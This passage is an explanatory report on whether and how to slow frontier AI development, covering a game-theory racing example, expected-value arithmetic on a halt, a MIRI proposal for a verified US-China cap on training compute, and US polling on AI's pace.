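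The signatories say that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats this as a game theory problem in which each side decides whether to start self-improving AI while a rival makes the same choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of disaster is 1 percent if neither of two companies starts, 10 percent if one does, and 12 percent if both do. A company that expects its rival to start can reduce the danger only from 12 to 10 percent by holding back, and it loses the race. An agreement not to start that both could verify would reduce the danger to 1 percent. Preparation is valuable because it makes such an agreement possible.

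Halting development requires the most confidence, because a halt would also lead to deaths. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk of extinction in half, but would also delay medical advances that would have saved 2 million people a year, so that 20 million people die because of the delay. In a world of 8 billion people, if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the halt saves 400 million lives on average and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it saves only 4 million, fewer than the delay takes. Lives saved equal lives lost at a risk of 0.5 percent. The case for halting also depends on whether other countries would respect the halt. If there is only a one-in-five chance that they would, and the halt achieves nothing otherwise, the break-even risk rises to 2.5 percent.

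Companies have so far slowed development only in small ways. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. Scher and colleagues at MIRI call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and propose a far larger step, an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research, since better methods could produce a dangerous system with less computing power.

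They acknowledge that this would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and they accept that governments lack the political will. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55 and 77 percent of American adults, depending on the poll, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has nevertheless rejected a slowdown, and the president has argued that "whoever wins AI, wins".

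Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that put the risk of extinction at 10 percent could therefore reasonably refuse to halt alone but still support a halt that China had accepted and inspectors could verify.
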